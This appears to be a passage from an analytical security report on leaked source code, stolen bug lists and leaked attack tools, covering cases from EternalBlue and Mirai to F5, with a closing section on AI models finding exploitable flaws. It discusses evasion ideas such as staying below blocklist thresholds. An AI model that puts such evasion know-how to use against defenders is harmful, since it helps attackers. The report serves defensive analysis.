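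The theft from Meta became public in October. Meta said that 99% of the stolen material was business data, mostly code, according to Infobae's *Meta afirma que unos 'hackers' accedieron a su GitHub y expusieron datos* (2026). Meta replaced the secrets it found in the affected repositories, but the reports don't include how many secrets there were or how long they had been exposed. Cybernews reports that the company detected the intrusion a few weeks before it began notifying people, and that its investigation found no evidence that the attackers had specifically targeted its data. A search found no further news after 14 October.

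The 99% figure measures volume, which is almost useless for judging danger. If each of Samsung's 6,695 secrets were 2,000 bytes, a generous estimate, they would total about 13 MB, or 0.007% of the 190 GB that Lapsus$ published. The keys that criminals used to sign malware were also a tiny part of the Nvidia leak.

CrowdSec has given the most detailed account of the three. It had let the former employee keep his GitHub access so he could finish some work. Someone used his account to copy the code on 22 May, and CrowdSec removed his access three days later.

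CrowdSec said on 17 September, the day after it learned of the theft, that no client data had leaked and that it had so far found no credential that would give an intruder further access. It corrected the statement about client data a day later. The Hacker News reports that the files contained the email addresses of 83 users and details of 51 potential investors. They also contained one credential that still worked, for an AWS notification service, but it only allowed its holder to publish messages to a single topic. According to CrowdSec, someone tried it on 17 August and gained no further access.

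The leak also exposed some useful design knowledge. CrowdSec's customers report attacks on their servers, and an algorithm uses these reports to decide which internet addresses to put on a shared blocklist. The code revealed the algorithm's thresholds, such as how many reports it takes to block an address. CrowdSec considered whether an attacker could use this to get a harmless address blocked, and concluded that it would still take reports from tens of trusted installations on tens of separate networks, which would be very expensive.

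Attackers can also misuse the thresholds by staying below them, which is easier because they don't have to fool anyone's software. If an attacker knows that an address gets blocked after 20 reports (an invented number), they can abandon each address after 19. CrowdSec says it can change the thresholds and often does, so the information should lose its value quickly.

In October, CrowdSec (2026) published an article by one of its data scientists, who said several curious people were already searching the code, apparently for a scandal about user data. He told them not to waste their time or "LLM tokens", so he evidently expected them to use language models. He also thought he would have done his core work in much the same way if the code had been public from the start, though he might have removed some stray comments.

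Another theft will soon provide more evidence. According to The Hacker News (2026), the password manager company 1Password disclosed in late November that intruders had taken source code and some customer information, but stressed that customers' password vaults were unaffected.

### Speed, skill, repair and visibility

The table uses cases from these thefts and earlier leaks to compare secrets with design knowledge.

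| | Embedded secrets | Design knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first use | Nvidia: malware signed with the stolen keys appeared one day after their publication | Windows 2000: an outsider published the bitmap flaw three days after Microsoft confirmed the leak |
| Skill needed | Twitch: GitGuardian picked out promising keys by type, date and repository name | CS:GO: two researchers worked for about 25 days and ran out of time before building an exploit |
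| Cost of repair | GitHub: about two days to replace the critical secrets | Riot: more than 15 months to bring a new anti-cheat system to *League of Legends* |
| Visibility of abuse | CrowdSec: the company could date a failed attempt to 17 August | Windows 2000: nobody has confirmed the claims that hackers kept new flaws for private use |

Attackers don't always use leaked secrets before they use knowledge of the design. As far as CrowdSec knows, nobody used its notification credential for 87 days after the theft, much longer than the keys view would predict. The thief may not have noticed it, or may have passed the code to someone else who did. The person who found the bitmap flaw in 2004 needed only a few days with the source code. Knowledge of the design can also stay useful for years. The file system flaw that attackers exploited in 2025 had been visible in the leaked Windows 2000 code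 for 21 years, if Twinkle matched the code correctly.

The difference in skill is more consistent. An attacker can use a working key without further research, and criminals can automate the search for more keys. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that in November 2026 attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to submit changes to 61,764 repositories to try to steal cloud credentials. The attackers could not have studied the design of that many programs by hand. Finding a new flaw takes much more work for each target, though AI tools that read code may reduce that work.

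A single secret is usually easy to replace, but replacing thousands takes a lot of work. If each of the 6,695 secrets in Samsung's code took half an hour, replacing them all would take about 3,350 hours, or a year's work for two people. The company would also have to know where each secret was in use, because cancelling the wrong one can stop a service from working.

Companies don't always replace exposed credentials quickly. In 2019, Samsung engineers had left dozens of projects open to the public. The files included credentials for an AWS account, according to Engadget's *Samsung leak exposed source code, passwords and employee data* (2019). Mossab Hussein, who found them, said he told Samsung on 10 April and that it did not cancel the keys to its code-hosting system until 30 April. Gizchina's *Samsung has lost its source code, passwords and employee data* also quotes Samsung as saying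 that it acted quickly. In June 2026, hackers put malware in more than 70 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, blamed compromised credentials that someone had forgotten to change.

Some design details, by contrast, are easy to replace. CrowdSec's thresholds are part of its design, but changing one mostly means editing a number. Samsung's bootloader is much harder to replace because millions of people already own phones that use it. The difficulty of repair therefore depends less on whether something is a secret or part of the design than on whether the owner planned to change it and controls every copy.

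In July 2022 a contractor for the US Department of Veterans Affairs copied some of the department's code, with embedded credentials, to a public GitHub page. The department found out two months later. FedScoop's *VA investigates breach after federal contractor publishes source code* reports that six foreign internet addresses had copied the code by then. The department's sources and its spokesperson disagreed about how powerful the credentials were. In principle, the department could check what each credential opened and search its logs for any use of it. But it could not tell from the record of those six downloads what the readers had learned about its systems, or whether they used that knowledge later.

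### Whether secrets do most of the damage

Secrets in stolen code have caused serious damage. In 2016 intruders got into one of Uber's private repositories, a breach that GitGuardian blames on poor password habits. They found an AWS key in the code and used it to copy the records of about 57 million passengers and drivers, without needing to find a flaw in Uber's software.

In the three thefts of 2026, at GitHub, Meta and CrowdSec, stolen credentials got the thieves into the repositories. Those credentials came from outside the stolen code, in GitHub's and CrowdSec's cases from developers' own machines, so the thefts are not further evidence of the damage done by secrets in the code. Trend Micro calls credential theft the "singular objective" of TeamPCP's campaign. In *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale* (Jacobs, 2026), a researcher at Palo Alto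 Networks says that long-lived credentials were the main reason the campaign succeeded. Both statements explain how companies lose their code, not what does the damage afterwards.

The known damage from secrets in the code was small in these three cases. CrowdSec reported one failed attempt, and neither GitHub nor Meta has reported any abuse. Quick replacement may explain the lack of reported abuse at GitHub. At CrowdSec, the damage was limited because the one working credential could do very little.

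The case that secrets in the code matter more than knowledge of the design rests on older thefts, such as those at Uber and Nvidia, and on what thieves such as the SolarWinds intruders searched for. But a criminal group that breaks into hundreds of companies will prefer something that works the same way at each one, even if knowledge of the design could do more harm to a particular company.

The record is also biased towards leaked credentials, because their use is easier to trace. When someone uses a stolen credential, the service usually logs the time, the account and the machine's address. An attack on a flaw found by reading the code may leave a log too, but nothing in it need point to the code. After the GitHub theft, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) advised organisations to look for unexpected copying of repositories, changes to access rights and suspicious code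 changes, and to replace exposed credentials. These steps are sensible, but they can't reveal that somebody has read and understood GitHub's code.

The size of this bias depends on how often each kind of abuse becomes public:

```
ratio in the record = true ratio × (p_secret / p_design)
```

Here p_secret is the chance that the abuse of a leaked secret becomes publicly known, and p_design is the same chance for an attack based on leaked design knowledge. Suppose p_secret is 50% and p_design is 5%, the figure from the earlier calculation about the Windows XP leak. If both kinds of abuse were equally common, the public record would contain ten cases involving secrets for every one involving design.

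In two well-documented cases, Uber and Nvidia, attackers used leaked secrets against real victims. None of the leaks discussed so far led to a confirmed attack that used design knowledge in the same way. With these invented rates, two known attacks using secrets would mean about four actual ones. If there had also been four attacks using design knowledge, the chance that none became public would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Even with 20 such attacks, five times as many, that chance would be about 36%. The record is therefore compatible with secrets causing nearly all the damage, but also with design knowledge causing more than secrets did.

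Two things could make the bias smaller than this. First, credential abuse can also be invisible. The thief who copied CrowdSec's code used a token that left no trace in the GitHub logs the company could check, and CrowdSec needed GitHub's help to trace the token's history. Second, organisations don't always report source code breaches, according to Communications of the ACM. If they are especially reluctant to admit that a forgotten password let someone in, the public record will be missing cases involving secrets too.

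An owner can reduce the bias by planting decoys before a leak. A fake AWS key in a repository can raise an alarm whenever someone tries it. For design knowledge, the owner could put a web address in the source code that appears nowhere else and that no real program uses. A request to that address would probably come from someone who had read the code, although an employee could visit it by accident. A careful attacker who read the code only to find flaws might never use either decoy.

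## Leaked attack tools and stolen bug lists

A thief who takes source code still has to find a flaw in it and write an exploit. Attackers can skip some or all of that work if the leaked material is a finished attack tool or a list of flaws the owner has not yet fixed. If this work is what holds attackers back, abuse should come fastest after a tool leaks, more slowly after a bug list is stolen, and more slowly still after source code leaks. A document that only describes a system's design should be the slowest to cause harm, because its reader has to work out where the real system might fail and often has no copy to test.

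### EternalBlue

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers claimed to have stolen attack tools from a hacking unit linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). EuRepoC's *MACI NotPetya* (2023) reports that the group first offered them to the highest bidder. On 14 April 2017 the group published a large set of tools for attacking Windows. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows network file sharing and let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, without the victim opening or clicking anything. Another, DoublePulsar, was a backdoor the attacker could leave on the machine.

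Microsoft had already fixed the flaw with a patch, described in *MS17-010* (2017), that came out on 14 March, a month before the release. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) reviewed 12 of the leaked exploits. Updates already covered nine, and the other three did not work on any version Microsoft still supported.

The timing made people suspect that someone had warned Microsoft. The Shadow Brokers had listed their tools in January, so the NSA could have known which tools might be released, and the March patch credited nobody with finding the flaws. A Microsoft spokesperson told Engadget that the company may leave out a finder's name for several reasons, including at the finder's request (*Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks*, 2017).

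| Date in 2017 | Event | Days from the release |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft publishes the patch | 31 before |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish the tools | 0 |
| 17 April | A tutorial on EternalBlue appears on a criminal forum | 4 or fewer |
| 18 April | A scan finds 30,626 machines with DoublePulsar | 4 |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 28 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 74 |

The security firm Recorded Future found the tutorial, which a respected member of a Russian-speaking criminal community had written. The infection counts come from internet scans reported in SC Media's *DoublePulsar malware spreading rapidly in the wild following Shadow Brokers dump*. On 21 April the testing company Below0Day found 56,586 infected machines, while the data firm BinaryEdge found 106,410. Microsoft said it doubted the accuracy of the reports.

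The growth rates are much closer. Below0Day's count had been 30,626 three days earlier, and BinaryEdge's reached 183,107 three days later. If growth is steady, the time a count takes to double is

```
days × ln 2 / ln(later count / earlier count)
```

This gives 3.4 days for Below0Day and 3.8 days for BinaryEdge. A scanner that consistently misses half of all infections, or counts each one twice, will still measure the growth rate correctly, so the rapid spread is better established than the totals. Check Point Research (2017), part of a company that sells security products, put the number of machines infected before WannaCry above 400,000.

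WannaCry was ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) says it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and officials estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. In March and April, the health service's IT body had told organisations to install the patch. Most of the infected devices that the IT body identified ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and a minority ran XP.

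NotPetya began in Ukraine on 27 June, through an update to tax software that many businesses there used, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*. It then used EternalBlue to spread to other machines and encrypted their disks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) puts the losses of three victims alone at nearly $1 billion. That sum overstates what the leak contributed, because NotPetya also spread using passwords it collected from infected machines, which let it reach patched computers.

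The machines found in the April scans carried DoublePulsar, the leaked backdoor itself. No comparable wave of attacks is known from the month between Microsoft's patch and the leak, when attackers could already have built their own exploit by studying the patch. Some infections may be older than the leak, since outsiders could not recognise DoublePulsar before then. The evidence linking this leak to victims is still far stronger than any from the Windows source code leaks.

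### Hacking Team's Flash exploits

The Hacking Team leak exposed exploits for flaws that nobody had patched. On Sunday, 5 July 2015, an intruder published the Italian spyware vendor's files, including a zero-day for Adobe Flash Player, a browser add-on for video and animation. By Monday afternoon, people were passing the zero-day around. According to a news report reproduced by Vulners (2015), the files contained only a harmless demonstration that opened the computer's calculator, but a detailed read-me probably helped criminals adapt it.

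Attackers quickly began using the leaked Flash zero-day. In *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits*, a post for the Finnish security firm F-Secure, Patricia reports that attacks on Flash rose from 6 July to 9 July. Six exploit kits, which are ready-made packages that attack people's browsers when they visit a malicious or hacked website, had adopted the zero-day. SecurityWeek reports that some of these attacks installed the Cryptowall ransomware and that the attacks started before Adobe had a patch. Adobe released one on 8 July, and F-Secure's counts began to fall about two days later.

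A few days after the first zero-day, people found another Flash flaw in the same files, according to Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days*. Both criminals and spies used the leaked material. Moran and Koehl (2015) tracked the two exploits in *The Italian Connection* and found several independent espionage groups using them.

### Mirai's source code

Mirai hijacked internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers and used the resulting network, called a botnet, to flood websites with traffic. It got in by trying well-known or factory-set passwords, and researchers matched its password list to 84 devices or manufacturers, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*.

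At the end of September 2016, Mirai's author, who used the name Anna-senpai, deliberately published its source code. According to Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak*, Anna-senpai hoped that other people's botnets would help hide the original. Although the release was source code, it belongs with the attack tools because the program already did what an attacker wanted, and a reader did not have to find any flaw in it.

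Anna-senpai claimed that Mirai had once controlled 380,000 devices but that the number had started to drop. The network operator Level 3 counted 213,000 infected devices before the release and 493,000 two weeks later, in the original botnet and several new ones. SecurityWeek explains that Level 3 got these numbers by watching the servers that controlled the botnets, so part of the increase might come from finding more servers. But *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Halderman, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2017) combined several kinds of measurement over seven months and also found strong growth, from an estimated 200,000–300,000 devices at the end of September to a peak of 600,000 at the end of November.

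Some of that growth came from features other people added. One group added an attack on home routers to its version, and that attack caused an outage for Deutsche Telekom customers in late November. The original code did not contain the attack, but the release gave the group working botnet code to add it to.

By the end of February 2017 the count had fallen to about 100,000, well below its level before the release. Comparing only September with February would make it look as if publishing the code had reduced infections.

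### An iPhone exploit kit that leaked in 2026

A limited search found no leaked exploit kit or ransomware builder (a program that makes custom ransomware) from 2025 or 2026 with a published count of later victims. The closest recent case is DarkSword, which used six flaws to take over iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several surveillance companies and suspected state groups had used it since at least November 2025.

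About a week after researchers identified DarkSword in March, a version leaked onto the internet. On 5 May, Schneier (2026) wrote in *DarkSword Malware* that people were using it more broadly, but gave no figures. Apple had fixed all six flaws between July 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *DarkSword*, so the main danger was to people who had not updated their phones. The leak's effect is hard to measure because some groups had already been using DarkSword for months. An attack in April could have come from one of them or from someone who downloaded the leaked version.

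### FireEye's stolen tools

FireEye, an American security firm, had a "red team" that attacked customers' networks with their permission to test the defences. On 8 December 2020, it announced that a state-sponsored group had stolen the team's tools. FireEye did not know whether the thieves meant to use or publish them, and the same day it released hundreds of countermeasures, including rules that other organisations could use to detect the tools (FireEye, 2020).

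FireEye said it had seen no evidence that anyone had used its stolen tools, according to a statement quoted in Schneier's *FireEye Hacked*. CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) also reported no known malicious use. Both statements were made around the time the theft was disclosed, when there had been little time for abuse to appear, but a limited search found no later report of an attack using the tools.

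The detection rules must have made the tools less attractive, but we can't tell how much the rules contributed, because the case differs from EternalBlue in other ways. None of FireEye's tools contained a zero-day, and the thieves apparently never published them, so ordinary criminals did not get a copy. A state-sponsored group capable of breaking into FireEye also had methods of its own that defenders had not just learned to recognise.

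Publishing the detection rules was still a good decision. They help defenders recognize the stolen tools and reveal little to thieves who already have the tools. The thieves can change the tools to avoid detection, but that takes the kind of work the stolen tools were supposed to save them.

### Mozilla's list of unfixed bugs

Mozilla keeps most of its bug reports public but restricts access to those about security flaws. An intruder got into the restricted reports with a privileged user's password, which the user had apparently reused on another website that was breached. The intruder had access from at least September 2014, and possibly from a year earlier.

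Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) gives an unusually precise account of the loss, because the system's logs recorded which bugs the intruder opened and when. The intruder read 185 non-public reports. Of these, 110 were private for reasons unrelated to software security and 22 described minor security flaws. The other 53 described severe ones, but Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those in the released version of Firefox. That left ten severe flaws that the intruder knew about before users had a fix:

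| Time from the intruder's access to the fix | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Less than 7 days | 2 |
| 7 to 36 days | 5 |
| 131, 157 and 335 days | 3 |

A known attack used one of the ten flaws to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. Mozilla patched the flaw on 6 August 2015, less than 36 days after the intruder read about it, so the attack must have started within that time.

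Mozilla says it believes the attacker used the stolen information, which is weaker than proof. A rough calculation supports it. Kenna Security's figures for 2019 imply that attackers exploit about 0.3% of vulnerabilities before a patch is available. At that rate, the chance that they would exploit at least one of ten so early is

```
1 − 0.997^10 ≈ 3%
```

Severe browser flaws attract more attackers than average ones, so the real figure is higher, but coincidence still looks like the less likely explanation.

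The three flaws that stayed open longest gave the intruder a combined 623 days to exploit them, more than three quarters of the total for all ten. Mozilla knows of no attack that used any of the three. They may have been too hard to exploit, or the intruder may have used them without being detected.

Firefox is open source, so anyone could already read the faulty code. The stolen bug list showed the intruder where to look. The case is therefore a fairly clean test of what a bug list adds to source code, and the list was enough for an attack on real users within weeks. F5's intruders took similar notes on bugs in 2025, along with the code.

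### Microsoft's bug database

Microsoft lost a much more valuable list in early 2013 and did not tell the public. Interaksyon's *BACK IN 2013* (2017), a Reuters story based on interviews with five former employees, reports that a skilled hacking group got into the database where the company tracked flaws in its own software, including critical, unfixed flaws in Windows. The former employees said the database had little protection beyond a password and that Microsoft probably fixed the flaws within months.

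Microsoft worried that the thieves were already using the flaws against other organisations, so it looked at breaches elsewhere and compared their timing with two dates for each flaw: when it entered the database and when Microsoft patched it. The reasoning behind such a comparison goes roughly like this:

| When the first known attack happened | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Before the flaw entered the database | The attackers learned of it somewhere else |
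| After the flaw entered the database but before the patch | The attackers may have used the stolen list, or found the flaw themselves |
| After the patch | The attackers may have worked out the flaw from the patch |

The comparison can rule out the stolen list as the source of the flaw used in a particular attack, but it can't prove that the list was the source, because the attackers could always have found the flaw independently. For example, Microsoft's study concluded that attackers had used flaws from the database but could have learned of them elsewhere.

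Three of the five former employees thought the study had too little data to rule out use of the stolen list. One said of their colleagues, "I don't think they did a very thorough job of discovering". One problem was that Microsoft relied on automatic crash reports to tell when attacks had started. A misfiring exploit can crash a program, and the computer may then send Microsoft a report. But sophisticated attacks mostly don't cause crashes, and computers with sensitive government information are the least likely to send reports. The method was therefore worst at detecting the attacks a skilled group would carry out with a stolen list.

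Missing the early attacks could also make them seem to start later than they did. If thieves quietly used a flaw in March, Microsoft patched it in April, and the first crash report arrived in May, the patch would seem to have prompted the attack.

Two current employees told Reuters that Microsoft stood by its assessment. That result helped justify keeping the theft quiet, so the company had a reason to prefer it. Microsoft's public statement in February 2013 mentioned a small number of infected computers but not the database. The former employees were anonymous, and readers can't check their account against the study.

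Microsoft could have run a better test by comparing the stolen flaws with those recorded after the thieves lost access. If attackers had exploited a larger share of the stolen flaws than of the later ones before Microsoft patched them, the theft would have been a likely cause. But as with the other outcome measures, too few flaws would probably have been exploited to settle the question.

### Whether less work means faster abuse

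The table sorts the cases by how much work the material left to an attacker.

| Material | Work left to the attacker | Case | Who got it | First known abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tool | Adapt it and choose targets | Hacking Team | Everyone | 1 day |
| Attack tool | Same | EternalBlue and DoublePulsar | Everyone | Within 4 days |
| Attack tool | Same | Mirai | Everyone | Within 2 weeks |
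| Attack tool | Same | FireEye | One group | None known |
| Bug list | Write the exploit as well | Mozilla | One intruder | Within 36 days |
| Bug list | Same | Microsoft | One group | None established |
| Source code | Find the flaw as well | Windows 2000 | Everyone | A public demonstration within days, but no confirmed victim |
| Source code | Same | Windows XP | Everyone | None known in six years |
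| Design document | Work out where the system might fail as well | No case so far | | |

Abuse roughly follows the expected order if we count only attacks on real victims. Published tools produced victims within days or weeks, Mozilla's bug list took up to 36 days, and nobody has confirmed an attack that came from reading the Windows source code. The exception is FireEye's tools, which needed less work to use than Mozilla's bug list but led to no known attack. This is probably because Mozilla's list described flaws that users could not yet patch, while FireEye's tools contained no zero-days.

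The number of readers matters too. Suppose that turning some leaked material into an attack takes a capable person *T* days on average, and that *n* such people work on it independently. If their times vary like the waiting times for random events (an exponential distribution), the first of them will finish after an average of

```
T / n
```

Many people were searching the leaked Windows 2000 code at once, so the quick discovery of the bitmap flaw doesn't show that finding flaws in source code is usually fast. For example, with invented numbers, if one person would take 60 days on average to find a flaw, the fastest of 30 people would take about two. Mozilla's bugs might likewise have led to attacks much sooner if the intruder had posted them on a public forum.

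Tools and bug lists are difficult to compare because all the tools with known abuse were available to everyone, while each bug list went to a single intruder or group. Some of the difference in how quickly they were abused could come from how many people had them, rather than how much work it took to use them. Abuse of a leaked tool is also easier to trace, since the tool turns up on victims' machines.

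None of the leaks so far consisted mainly of design documents, so placing these documents at the bottom of the table is a prediction, and it depends on what they contain. A security review that lists known weaknesses is partly a bug list, and its reader can start writing exploits straight away. A document that gives an alarm's exact threshold, like the reporting thresholds in CrowdSec's code, may leave an attacker even less to do, because they only have to stay below it.

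## What the most capable attackers already know

The most capable attackers are state services and comparable groups with the staff and money to find their own zero-days. The hackers who reached Microsoft's bug database in 2013 were good enough to break into Microsoft, so they could probably have found Windows flaws without the database. Attackers at this level may also learn little from leaked source code, either because they can work from the binary or because they have already read the code.

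### Governments with lawful access

In January 2003 Microsoft (2003) announced the Government Security Program, which gives national governments controlled access to Windows source code. NATO and Atlas, an organisation acting for Russia's agency for government communications, signed up. The programme covered Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003). Code for all three later leaked, but some governments could read the XP code more than 17 years before it appeared on 4chan.

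The programme has grown since. Microsoft's *Program Overview* lists more than 70 participating agencies and five inspection centres, including one in China. Its newer *Government Security Program* lists more than 100 agencies and four centres. Agency staff can search the code on a read-only website, and Microsoft's *Online Access to Source Code* includes "Look for or validate vulnerabilities" among the example uses. At the centres, staff can also inspect the code with advanced tools, according to Microsoft's *Transparency Centers*.

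An agency that finds a flaw this way could report it to Microsoft or pass it to colleagues who break into computers. It is unclear whether any agency has passed one on, and Microsoft would find it hard to prove. The programme was closed to governments under US trade embargoes, such as those of Cuba and Iran, so they could learn more from a public leak than a participant would.

Other groups may have had the XP code through private circulation, if the rumours from before 2020 are true. Skilled attackers also keep finding flaws in products whose code has never been public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, including at least ten used by Chinese espionage groups. Companies that sell spyware to governments accounted for more than the traditional state espionage groups did, so a government without its own researchers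 can buy much of this ability. But the count doesn't show how attackers found the flaws, and some attackers may have had stolen source code. Outsiders also don't know whether the makers of EternalBlue had read Windows code.

### Why states still steal source code

Top-tier attackers steal source code, which suggests that it is useful to them. The SolarWinds intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, read and downloaded some of Microsoft's code in 2020. In March 2024, Microsoft said the same group, which it now calls Midnight Blizzard, had used information from stolen corporate email to get into some of the company's source code repositories.

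Russian spies were stealing Microsoft's code years after a Russian organisation had joined the company's lawful code-sharing programme. One likely reason is that the programme offered Windows, while the SolarWinds intruders took code from Azure, a hosted service whose programs outsiders mostly cannot get even in compiled form. Another likely reason is privacy. Government readers log in to Microsoft's website with individual accounts, so the company can presumably see what they look for, whereas a thief can search a stolen copy unobserved and with any tool.

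The thefts are still weak evidence that the group wanted design knowledge. Microsoft found that the group's search terms in the SolarWinds intrusion were aimed at passwords and keys, and in 2024 the group was also trying to use secrets it had found in the stolen email.

Google's researchers suspect that some state groups steal code specifically to find flaws in it. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, at Google's incident response business Mandiant, describe break-ins at American law firms, software providers and technology companies since March 2025. The intruders used a backdoor called Brickstorm and probably had links to China. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, told The Record that the intruders could use their access to discover zero-days for future attacks. Charrier and colleagues later called this a possible "new paradigm", in which attackers use stolen code and development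 documents to find zero-days for years.

The researchers present all of this as a possibility and don't trace any zero-day to a stolen file. The same intruders paid particular attention to senior executives' email, which is ordinary espionage.

### What followed the theft from F5

The theft from F5 is the best recent test, because a state-linked group took both source code and notes on unfixed flaws. The code was for BIG-IP, a line of devices that manage traffic and logins at the edge of a company's network. F5 detected the intrusion on 9 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025). The intruders had links to China and had by then been inside for at least a year.

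F5 disclosed the theft on 15 October and released patches the same day. CISA immediately issued an emergency directive. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes CISA's warning that the source code could give the thieves a "technical advantage" and help them find logical flaws and zero-days. CISA thus believed the code could help even a group that was already highly capable.

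A week later, in F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), the company's security chief said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws described in the stolen notes. The October patches covered the high-severity flaws, and customers had downloaded the new releases 24,000 times. The company also said it knew of no undisclosed flaw that was critical or allowed remote code execution.

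When F5 patched CVE-2025-53521 that October, it described the flaw as a way to disrupt a BIG-IP device. In March 2026 it learned that the flaw let an attacker run code on the device without logging in, and that attackers were doing so. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog. Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* concludes that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data", but offers no evidence beyond the flaw's appearance in the October batch of patches.

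The date of the first attack would help show how the attackers learned of the flaw, as it did when Microsoft studied its stolen bug database. An attack before the patch of 15 October 2025 would point towards the stolen notes or code, while later attackers could have learned of the flaw from the patch. F5 has not said when the attacks began, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). It also has not said publicly whether this flaw was in the stolen notes.

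In September 2026 Sophos described a hidden backdoor built for BIG-IP, and F5 linked related activity to the same flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers deploy Linux rootkit on F5 BIG-IP APM devices* (2026), the backdoor's installer could survive BIG-IP upgrades, and the backdoor hid inside scripts for BIG-IP's web portal. Its makers clearly knew the product well, but anyone who owns a BIG-IP device can study those scripts and upgrades. F5 also found that they had tampered with its integrity checker on only one disk partition, a mistake that let an upgrade undo the change in at least one case.

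On 22 September 2026 F5 disclosed a second exploited flaw, CVE-2026-94127, this time a zero-day, which also gave attackers control without a login. It affects versions 17.1.0 and 17.5.0, which F5 was already selling when it disclosed the theft, so the faulty code could have been in the stolen files. The thieves took only part of the BIG-IP code, however. Neither F5 nor CISA has named the attackers or their targets, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

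A new zero-day appeared about 11 months after the disclosure, as the map view predicts. But attackers target devices like these anyway, and Charrier and colleagues counted 21 zero-days in security and networking products in 2025. If we assume that attackers normally exploit one new BIG-IP flaw a year, the Poisson formula gives two or more in 26% of years by chance alone. The F5 theft is the best candidate so far for a theft of source code that led to attacks on real victims, but nobody has published proof.

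### How often two finders find the same flaw

Research on rediscovery, in which someone independently finds a flaw that someone else already knows, gives indirect evidence of how much even strong attackers know. If skilled people kept finding the same flaws, a top-tier group would already know most of what a leak could reveal. Rare rediscovery would mean that each group knows only a small part of the flaws that exist.

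*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws the group was keeping secret. On average, an exploit and its flaw went almost seven years before public disclosure.

In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published a much higher estimate in *Taking Stock*. They searched the bug records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL for separate reports of the same flaw, and estimated that 15% to 20% of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities were found independently by two or more people within a year.

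The two studies counted different things. RAND could count a rediscovery only when it became public, so its figure leaves out flaws that another group had also found but kept secret. Its collection was also selective, because exploit developers have little use for a flaw that somebody will soon report. Herr and colleagues used records from popular projects where many researchers search the same code, often for rewards and with similar tools. They, too, could count only people who reported what they found.

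The gap between the estimates matters more over time. If a constant share *r* of the secret flaws becomes known each year, the share still secret after *k* years is

```
(1 − r)^k
```

At RAND's rate, 75% of the flaws would still be unknown to outsiders after five years, compared with only 33% to 44% at the higher rates. These figures rest on the rough assumption that the rate is constant. Over 14 years, a constant rate would mean outsiders found 56% of the flaws RAND studied, while the study's own figure for the whole period was about 40%.

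Overlap can also give an estimate of how many flaws exist. Suppose that one team finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same. If every flaw is equally easy to find, the second team's share of the first team's flaws should match its share of all *N* flaws:

```
m / a ≈ b / N,  so  N ≈ a · b / m
```

In a hypothetical example, if the teams find 60 and 50 flaws and have 3 in common, the estimate of *N* is about 1,000 flaws, and the first team knows 6% of them. In practice, some flaws are much easier to find than others, and both teams tend to find those. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so the first team's real share is probably even smaller.

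Low overlap therefore weakens the claim that the most capable attackers have nothing to learn from source code, which could still lead them to flaws they had missed. They may not need those flaws, though, because a service with several working attacks on Windows gains little from one more until Microsoft fixes the flaws those attacks use. Neither study measured the overlap between two state services, which would be the most useful figure here.

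### AI search of source code

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel's source code for bugs automatically. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the system flagged 2,300 possible bugs and reproduced 1,700 of them. It then built 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploit. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, has paid $20,000 for a single flaw of this kind.

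These are the company's own results, and such an exploit is useful only to someone who already has a foothold on the machine. Other models have found flaws that attackers can exploit without a foothold. A researcher at Anthropic reported one in how Linux sets up network connections, and the company says its Claude model wrote a program that used the flaw to take over a server. The mistake had been in the published source code since version 4.4 came out in 2016, so access to the code alone had not been enough for anyone to find and report it.

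AI may also make rediscovery more common. In November 2026 the security firm Xint reported five critical flaws in NGINX, an open-source web server that F5 owns. Help Net Security's *NGINX2Root* (2026) names five other teams that had independently found two of the five. TechRadar's *AI finds 'internet breaker' security flaws in NGINX* says the researchers used AI tools and that one of the shared flaws was a decade old. An overlap of two in five is far above either estimate from 2017, but five flaws from one news story are very weak evidence. If that much overlap becomes typical, secret stockpiles will lose value much faster, because people using similar models will keep finding the same flaws.

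### AI search of binaries

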